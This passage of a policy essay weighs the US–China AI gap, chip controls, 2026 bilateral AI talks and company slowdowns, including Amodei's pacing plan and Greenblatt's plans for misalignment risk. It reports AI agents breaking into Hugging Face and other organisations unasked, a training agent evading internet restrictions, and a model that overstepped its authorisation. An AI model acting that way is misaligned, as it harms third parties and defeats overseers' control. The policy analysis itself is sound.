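The estimates also disagree about whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so Chinese models have caught up somewhat on its tests. Epoch AI put the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and slightly more in May 2026. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two governments' institutes found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks. It was still the best open-weight model they had tested, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier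 US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

All these comparisons omit models that companies haven't released. If an American company finishes a model and doesn't release it, the measured gap shrinks as Chinese models approach the public American ones, although the real gap hasn't changed. Delaying a release leaves the company's internal lead intact, while delaying training uses some of it up. Chinese companies can hold models back too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Until the weights were published, a strict comparison of open and closed models would have counted China's newest model with the closed American ones.

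Benchmarks are another source of error, because developers can train towards well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. On that basis Epoch's four months could be closer to eight. But private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them on Chinese models often use third-party hosts to keep their questions secret, and some hosts may run the models badly.

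Scores also don't show what people use a model for. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think almost nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the sensation it caused in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If they are right, Chinese companies gained more ground in practical use between those releases than the benchmark gap suggests.

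A model well behind the leaders can also be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A six-month lead doesn't protect an American company, or anyone else, from such attacks.

The gap in chips is much larger than the gap in models. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was "several years behind" in producing frontier chips in quantity, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. An advantage in chips should eventually produce better models, but theft and distillation (training one model on another's answers) reduce that benefit. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Anthropic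 has argued that if the US and its allies stopped distillation and the evasion of export controls, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

If Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American models, a US slowdown would slow them a little too, because they would have less to learn from. A month's delay might then shorten the US lead by less than a month. Supporters of a US lead rarely discuss this effect, and nobody has measured it. It wouldn't help if someone stole a model during the delay.

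Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises the more basic objection that people who talk about leading in AI seldom say on which capabilities, by how much or for how long. He also asks why model capabilities should count as decisive while manufacturing, energy and alliances get little attention. The complaint is fair, but the gap between models is the right one to look at when asking whether American developers have room to slow down. Amodei's own estimate of that gap is close to the measurements. He wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

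### What the pauses of 2026 were for

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on what precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

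The new condition applies the leadership-first argument on a smaller scale, since only a company that is clearly ahead has to stop. Anthropic therefore promises least when the race is closest, which is when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least caution. American competitors count as well as Chinese ones, and if American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have to pause unless it counts a few months as a significant lead.

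Anthropic argues in its defence that a company achieves little by stopping alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports the company's statement that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is probably true of a long pause, but not of one shorter than the company's lead.

Companies stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

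The next stoppage went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. It set no end date and said training would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem, that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

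In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. By the end of August, it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These cases show that companies can stop expensive work quickly when they have to. They are weaker evidence that any company uses a lead to work on safety. Each company had an obvious fault to repair and a reputation to protect, so stopping doesn't necessarily mean it had become more cautious. A company that slowed down when nothing had just gone wrong would be better evidence.

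### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

Anthropic came closer to that in September 2026, when Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a group of agents. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet.

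He also said that in 2023 he would have asked anyone proposing a slowdown what researchers would do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone competently, so researchers could learn little from them about preventing deception. He thinks current models give researchers a great deal to study. If a slowdown gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and researchers spent it on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend), it could greatly reduce the risk.

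His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. They would work inside the company, check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
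- The US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express) reports Amodei's view that any slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies. He backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes he accepts that the size of the US lead limits how much the democracies can slow down by themselves.

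*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that Anthropic soon promised to take in embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote "we will do the same". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but that President Trump refused to slow anything down. Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November.

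In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the speed at which AI builds AI and the overall pace of development. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

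He also listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own. It had moved the start of its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, from November to January. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes his promise to wait longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress on safety and security by then, and his assurance that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another. More than 100 technical employees moved from work on more capable models to alignment and other safety projects, Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

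This is evidence for the leadership-first strategy, or at least for one company's version of it. Unlike delaying a release, delaying training uses up some of a lead, and Anthropic says nobody forced it to delay. But the delay was only partial, as smaller research projects continued and Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic had gone public by then, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

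Leavy (2026) criticized the plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreeing with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. Other critics pointed out that Google had not slowed down. It had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and could pass Anthropic while Anthropic waits.

David Karpf, who has spent years analyzing essays by technology executives, doubted that the industry could restrain itself. He observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote the first essay. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November proposals partly answer this objection, since he wants regulators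 to be able to block training or deployment, but the objection stands until Congress passes such a law.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, questions the reason for leading at all. Amodei's case for Anthropic rests on a "race to the top", in which a responsible company shows that good practices are possible and competitors copy them. Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can have some of this influence without leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that the race to the top doesn't justify also racing to build more capable AI if, as he believes, even the best practices are inadequate. He agrees with Amodei that the US is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

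### Comparing the lead with the delays

It helps to put the lead, the delays and the extra time Amodei wants into the same unit.

| | Weeks |
| --- | --- |
| US lead over China, at four months | 17 |
| US lead over China, at eight months | 35 |
| US lead over China, at twelve months | 52 |
| OpenAI's pause in some training, August | 2 |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least 6 |
| Extra time Amodei wants before critical capabilities | 52 to 104 |

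If Chinese companies kept their previous pace, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a third of a four-month US lead or an eighth of a twelve-month one. The US lead actually shrank by less than that, because other American companies kept going. The delay mainly reduced Anthropic's lead over them. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where those companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and if "a few" means three, six weeks is nearly half of that gap. Competition inside the US probably limited the delay more than competition with China did.

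The extra year or two that Amodei wants developers to have is at least as long as the whole US lead, by today's estimates. Even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to lock in would only just cover it, leaving nothing to bargain with. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy could give developers this time without sacrificing the US lead. That would require an agreement or chip controls to slow China by about as much as the US slows itself. A group that takes his target seriously therefore has good reason to want talks with China, even if its first priority is staying ahead.

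Anthropic's other commitment is to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared the plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and he now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

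Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, within the year or two that Amodei wants. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because the company could continue capability research with its older models during each wait. The comparison shows how much of the proposed slowdown depends on legislation. Anthropic describes its own 14-day wait as an experiment and a first small step, which is accurate by this arithmetic.

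Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has described what different amounts of time would require. His 2025 post *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* sorts plans by how much political will there is:

- In Plan A, a strong international agreement largely ends the race and allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years.
- In Plan B, the US government makes the lead of American companies a top national security priority, and they can spend one to three years on reducing the risk.
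- In Plan C, the government does little, but the leading company has a lead of two to nine months and spends much of it on safety.
- In Plan D, the leading company isn't willing to do that, and perhaps 10 to 30 concerned employees do what they can with about 3% of its computing power.

These differences affect what kind of safety work is possible. With ten years, people could do a lot of basic research themselves and give institutions time to adapt. A company with a few months would have to focus on catching dangerous behaviour and making its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the remaining research. The employees in Plan D would mostly be limited to precautions that need few resources and don't get in the company's way.

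Amodei's year or two fits Plan B, which needs a government that wants it. The current government has signed a voluntary accord with the companies but rejects a slowdown. Six weeks is less than the shortest lead in Plan C, and Anthropic hasn't promised to spend most of its lead on safety. But it has reassigned more than 100 employees, well above what Greenblatt imagines for Plan D, so it seems to fall between C and D. Someone who hoped a leadership-first company would follow Plan C can reasonably be encouraged that Anthropic is moving that way and disappointed that it hasn't gone further.

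### What to ask a developer that says it is slowing down

Funders and officials can't inspect a training run, but they can ask whether the company has published a condition for slowing down and whether anyone outside the company could tell that it had been met. A condition based on "a significant lead" is hard to check because companies don't know how far along their rivals' unreleased models are. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all. A condition tied to a company's own test results would be easier to apply. It might require training to stop if a model leaves its authorised environment more than a stated number of times in a stated number of trials.

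Money and staff are harder to fake than statements. The figure to ask for is the share of a company's technical staff and computing power that goes to safety, since 100 people could be a large or a small part of the staff. Greenblatt's 3% is a useful reference point, because that is about how much he expects safety research to get at a company that doesn't take the problem very seriously. The length of the transfers also matters. If Anthropic's employees return to capability work in January, the company will have moved much less effort into safety than the announcement suggested.

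The most valuable sign is an outsider who can confirm the other signs. Embedded evaluators could do this if they have enough qualified people, can publish their findings without the company's approval, and keep their access after an unflattering report. The ChinaTalk discussion covered METR's "monopoly on trust" and CAISI's $10 million, and concluded that none of this would last without legislation. An evaluator that every company relies on could become overstretched, or reluctant to offend the companies that give it access.

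Anthropic's January decision will be worth watching. The company has said it will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security isn't satisfactory, but it judges that progress itself. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders will need the evaluators to tell them whether they agreed that Anthropic was ready.

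## Checking what competition does to agreement with China

Many coordination-first groups believe that talk of a race and chip controls destroy the trust an agreement with China would need, while many leadership-first groups believe that pressure makes China more willing to negotiate. The diplomacy of 2026 doesn't fit either belief very well. On 16 November the US tightened its chip controls, and three days later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and discussed the risks of AI. Their governments have agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of incidents, but neither has agreed to develop AI more slowly.

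### What China wants from AI

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies used those fears. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

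The plans China has published since then are mostly about the economy. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get industries to use AI so that the economy grows and the country can cope with its demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

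Several China specialists told Transformer that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology like these, rather than a weapon that will decide who dominates the world. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots, partly because they have fewer chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks this suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data from particular sectors. Graham Webster of Stanford finds that Chinese discussion includes little of the American story in which one lab crosses a threshold and begins a new era.

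The article argues against the race narrative and quotes no specialist who disagrees. It discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has also funded CSET, where some of the case for chip controls was made.

The contrary evidence comes mostly from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his ultimate goal was superintelligence. Transformer replies that these companies spend far less than American ones, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is still much less than the hundreds of billions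 of dollars going into American data centres.

Transformer also points out that China's government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a large state-run AGI project would require. That is good evidence against such a project, but the US government hasn't centralised computing power either, and American companies are racing one another anyway. Most likely, China's government isn't racing to superintelligence, but some Chinese companies would build it if they could.

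An agreement would therefore have to bind those companies, and Beijing has some of the means to do it. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. The assessments are largely about censorship, but they let regulators keep a model off the market. They would be less effective against a dangerous model that a company trained and used only internally. Officials have also begun to address the risk of losing control of AI, which is covered in a government-backed safety framework from September 2025.

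If Beijing mainly wants AI for factories and hospitals, it would give up fairly little by promising not to build superintelligence. A cap on chips or computing power would be a bigger sacrifice, because ordinary applications run on the same hardware. Coordination-first groups should probably consider this difference when choosing what to ask China to sign.

### What the chip controls have done

The official reason for the October 2022 controls was fear that China would use advanced chips to model weapons and modernise its forces. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The US had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead.

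Beliefs about AGI were also a reason for the controls. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces this reasoning to AI safety researchers who thought computing hardware was a practical place to control AI. They were at first worried about misuse by anyone, and policymakers later used the idea against China in particular. Some of the officials behind the controls had worked at CSET. Transformer reports that the controls came partly from a belief that AGI would give a decisive strategic advantage. But it also reports that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared, a month after the rule, so the belief probably explains the later controls better than the first ones.

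The US has since changed course several times. It widened the controls in 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 Biden issued a framework governing chip exports to most of the world, which Trump withdrew that May. In April 2025 Trump's government banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. It allowed sales again that summer, and in December it approved the more powerful H200. Some of Trump's advisers, including David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, did not think AGI was near. They thought the US would win by having the world run on American technology. On that view, selling chips to China can help the US win.

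The best evidence on whether the controls have slowed China comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, though Anthropic wants the controls and so has an interest in making that claim.

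The Cairo Review takes DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls failed, and says that even Eric Schmidt now more or less admits it. Schmidt chaired the commission that recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. But DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on H800 chips. Nvidia had designed these to meet the 2022 rule, and they remained legal to sell to China until October 2023. So R1 shows that the first rule was too loose, but it is weaker evidence of what a tighter one would do. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be today without any controls.

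The controls have probably also encouraged China to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was building up its own supply, although he thought it was "probably many years behind". Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips well before 2022, so the controls can at most have sped this up, and nobody has measured by how much.

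The US can trade away a restriction in a negotiation only if China still wants it lifted, and a country that turns down the best chips on offer may not want that very much. If Chinese chips keep improving, an offer to relax the controls will be worth less each year. People who support the controls as a bargaining tool should therefore want to negotiate fairly soon.

There is less evidence that the controls harmed talks. The Cairo Review says US policy "has blocked" progress towards an international safety regime, but gives no case of China refusing an AI safety proposal because of the chip controls. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, while the controls were in force. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments didn't repeat the Geneva talks under Biden, and the controls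 may have been one reason.

### The talks of 2026

The year's diplomacy began with trade when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. The White House summary, as reported in Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, covered aircraft, beef, soybeans, and new boards for trade and investment. The article does not mention AI. Shortly before the summit, the Wall Street Journal had reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side.

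In September, Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the two countries' first AI dialogue under Trump, though not their first overall. Bessent said the US had proposed a way for each country to notify the other, and wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats".

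Trump was less enthusiastic. Before the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). At the White House on 24 September, Xi listed AI first among the topics to discuss and said it must always remain under human control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*, 2026).

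The two governments then published lists of what they had agreed. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), they would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", meet again in November and establish a channel for AI incidents. The American list, published in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), has the same two items in nearly the same words. It calls the technology "super intelligence" and claims that both leaders agreed to use that term, but the Chinese list doesn't mention such an agreement. The Chinese list puts AI seventh of its eight items.

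The channel could be valuable if an AI system escaped a company's control and attacked computers in the other country, because the victim might otherwise suspect the company's government. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, although the summit had produced no breakthrough.

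Bessent described a slightly more ambitious dialogue on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, but told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the US and China.

Six days later the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, to stop Chinese companies from using overseas data centres to rent computing power they couldn't legally build at home. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Beijing also warned of countermeasures, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Under the two countries' trade truce, Washington was supposed to hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept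 supplying critical minerals. American officials had been complaining that too few rare earths were arriving.

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried in Global Times (2026). On the same trip, Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

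He also told NBC that he and Xi agreed guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which draws on Reuters. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. He was firmer in the White House briefing room on 20 November. "We're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us," he said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

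Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI carry out major military actions autonomously. This understanding is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human who approves whatever the system suggests would arguably satisfy the understanding as Bessent described it.

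| Reported agreement | Where it comes from | What is still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments' lists, September | An agenda |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' lists, September | Which incidents count |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent's speech, 10 November, as something he expected | Chinese confirmation |
| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | A written text and any means of checking |
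| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's briefing, 20 November | Content and timetable |

Only the first two are firm enough for a policy group to cite as agreements between the two governments. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The next chance to put more in writing is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Officials had also left tariffs and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January, for that meeting, so AI will have to compete with trade for the leaders' attention.

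### Whether rivalry limited the talks

China objected to the chip controls but went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting and stayed in the AI dialogue. It has broken off talks in protest before, suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because the US was selling weapons to Taiwan. Since it didn't do so this time, talks at this level can survive controls this strict. However, the new rule was only three days old when the leaders met, and China might still retaliate.

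The claim that pressure makes China willing to negotiate isn't much better supported. Xi raised AI himself in Washington, and China has been calling for international AI governance since at least 2023. China has not publicly offered to limit its most advanced models in exchange for chips, as it might have if American pressure were working as its supporters hope. The bargain that did involve technology restrictions was about minerals, and China was applying pressure too. The US held back new controls partly because it needed rare earths.

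Fear of AI itself is at least as good an explanation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and by September officials in both countries were worried about systems that neither government could contain. Both leaders also wanted a calm year in trade. We can't tell how much the controls contributed, because so many causes were acting at once.

Nobody knows, either, whether the two countries would have agreed on more without the rivalry. The agreements so far needed very little trust, because each side gave up almost nothing by talking and sending warnings. A limit on training powerful models would be much harder to agree on, since each government would have to let the other check its compliance. Chip controls could make that checking much more difficult. A Chinese company that uses smuggled chips, or rents chips abroad through a front company, has good reason to hide them, and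 an agreement on computing power would require it to declare them. The US might have to offer an amnesty for those chips before China could give an honest count.

China also hasn't had much opportunity to refuse limits on AI. Trump ruled them out before Xi arrived in September and said after the summit that the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Until an American government makes a specific offer, such as a shared ceiling on training runs, China's silence about limits is weak evidence that it would reject them. This weakens the argument that China will race whatever the US does, but coordination-first groups can't show that China would accept limits either.

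Bessent combines the two strategies. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says American labs must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". The second claim is plausible for a rule against autonomous attacks, which leaves both countries free to build better models. It would be much less plausible for an agreement to slow down, which directly affects who is ahead.

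### The cost of seeking contact

People who seek contact with China can be criticised for it at home. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at a panel on Capitol Hill and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded, said that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that Sanders was "walking right into it". Around the same time, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the US set the global standard.

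Less than five months later, Bessent was setting up an AI dialogue with Chinese officials. Contact with China can look like statesmanship from a Treasury Secretary even when it gets a left-wing senator accused of naivety. A leadership-first group with a record of toughness on China can therefore help groups that favor coordination by defending their meetings in public or attending them. It would risk some of its reputation in Washington, but probably less than a group already seen as soft on China.

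Chinese advocates of safety have the same difficulty. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the US is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but American words could plausibly affect Chinese policy in this way.

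Talk of a race for dominance is therefore a better target for criticism than chip controls. The controls may gain time for safety work, which is worth something even if they reduce trust somewhat. The talk gains no time, and a leadership-first group could drop it immediately without giving up any policy it cares about.

### Whether other countries could broker an agreement

Some people who doubt that Washington and Beijing will agree by themselves look to middle powers, countries with some influence over AI but little chance of winning the race to lead it. These countries would still share in any catastrophe, so they have good reason to want limits. Some also make things that both sides need. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and equipment, and South Korean memory.

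Britain has had some success as a host. Its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced a declaration, signed by the US and China, that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from AI. An article in the Cairo Review credits the process with helping to establish a network of government institutes that test advanced models. Its author attended a closed meeting at the Paris summit in February 2025 where China presented its own network of safety organisations. China signed the Paris declaration, but the US and Britain declined to.

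Nuclear diplomacy offers a more encouraging example. In 1958 Ireland began pressing the United Nations to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later. Ireland kept the idea alive until the US and the Soviet Union decided that a treaty suited them both and wrote most of the text. But the treaty let both of them keep their weapons, whereas a limit on frontier AI would have to restrain the two countries that negotiated it.

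Middle powers have less room to act than their place in the supply chain suggests. The US pushed Japan and the Netherlands into joining its chip controls, and both depend on the US for defence, so China would have reason to doubt their neutrality. Singapore or Switzerland would be easier for Beijing to accept, but neither has much leverage. China is also offering smaller countries open AI models to win their support, which may make some of them reluctant to back limits on those models.

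Trump and Xi seem to prefer dealing with each other directly. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the US had hollowed out the G20's agenda and was treating the summit as a setting for their meeting. Other governments are unlikely to broker a treaty under those conditions, but they could prepare parts of one. For example, experts from several countries could meet in Singapore or Geneva to draft the list of events that the incident channel needs to cover. Third countries would have their own reason to take part, since an escaped AI system could damage their networks too and the channel is only for Washington and Beijing.

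## Checking whether the China argument displaces safety rules at home

Coordination-first groups also say that "beat China" gives American politicians and companies an excuse to avoid safety rules at home. The record partly supports this. Opponents of regulation have used the argument repeatedly since 2018, and in May 2026 it helped delay, and probably weaken, a federal safety measure. But several states passed safety laws despite the argument, and the federal government adopted some precautions because officials saw them as a matter of national security.

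### Who uses the argument

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and two co-authors, makes the charge most fully. It traces the history of how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to ask for chip controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One of the co-authors drew on the paper for the Transformer article about Silicon Valley and the AI race. Hashim edits Transformer, so the article isn't an independent check on the paper. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, but this doesn't obviously favour the article's conclusions, because the article counts groups that Coefficient Giving has funded among those that spread the idea of a race.

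An early example came in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI cited China more to seek money than to avoid rules. Both asked for a larger Pentagon budget for AI, and both won large defence contracts in those years.

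*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a separate analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, similarly found that industry witnesses linked American values to unfettered AI development and that several senators then repeated the link. But some witnesses brought up China to make a different point. The head of DeepMedia AI told senators not to copy China's state-driven regulation, an argument about what kind of rules to have that doesn't depend on a race.

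Both studies show that people use the China argument. Showing that it changes decisions is much harder. A company that would lose money from a rule will oppose it with or without China, and a politician who already dislikes regulation can pick up the argument afterwards. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks later said R1 showed the repeal was right, but R1 can't have been the reason for it.

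Biden's record weakens the strong version of the charge that the China argument displaces safety rules. His officials were preoccupied with beating China, yet his 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to make companies share safety test results with the government. The same rivalry accompanied more regulation under Biden and less under the next president. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", which presumably includes safety rules.

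### How much the argument changed

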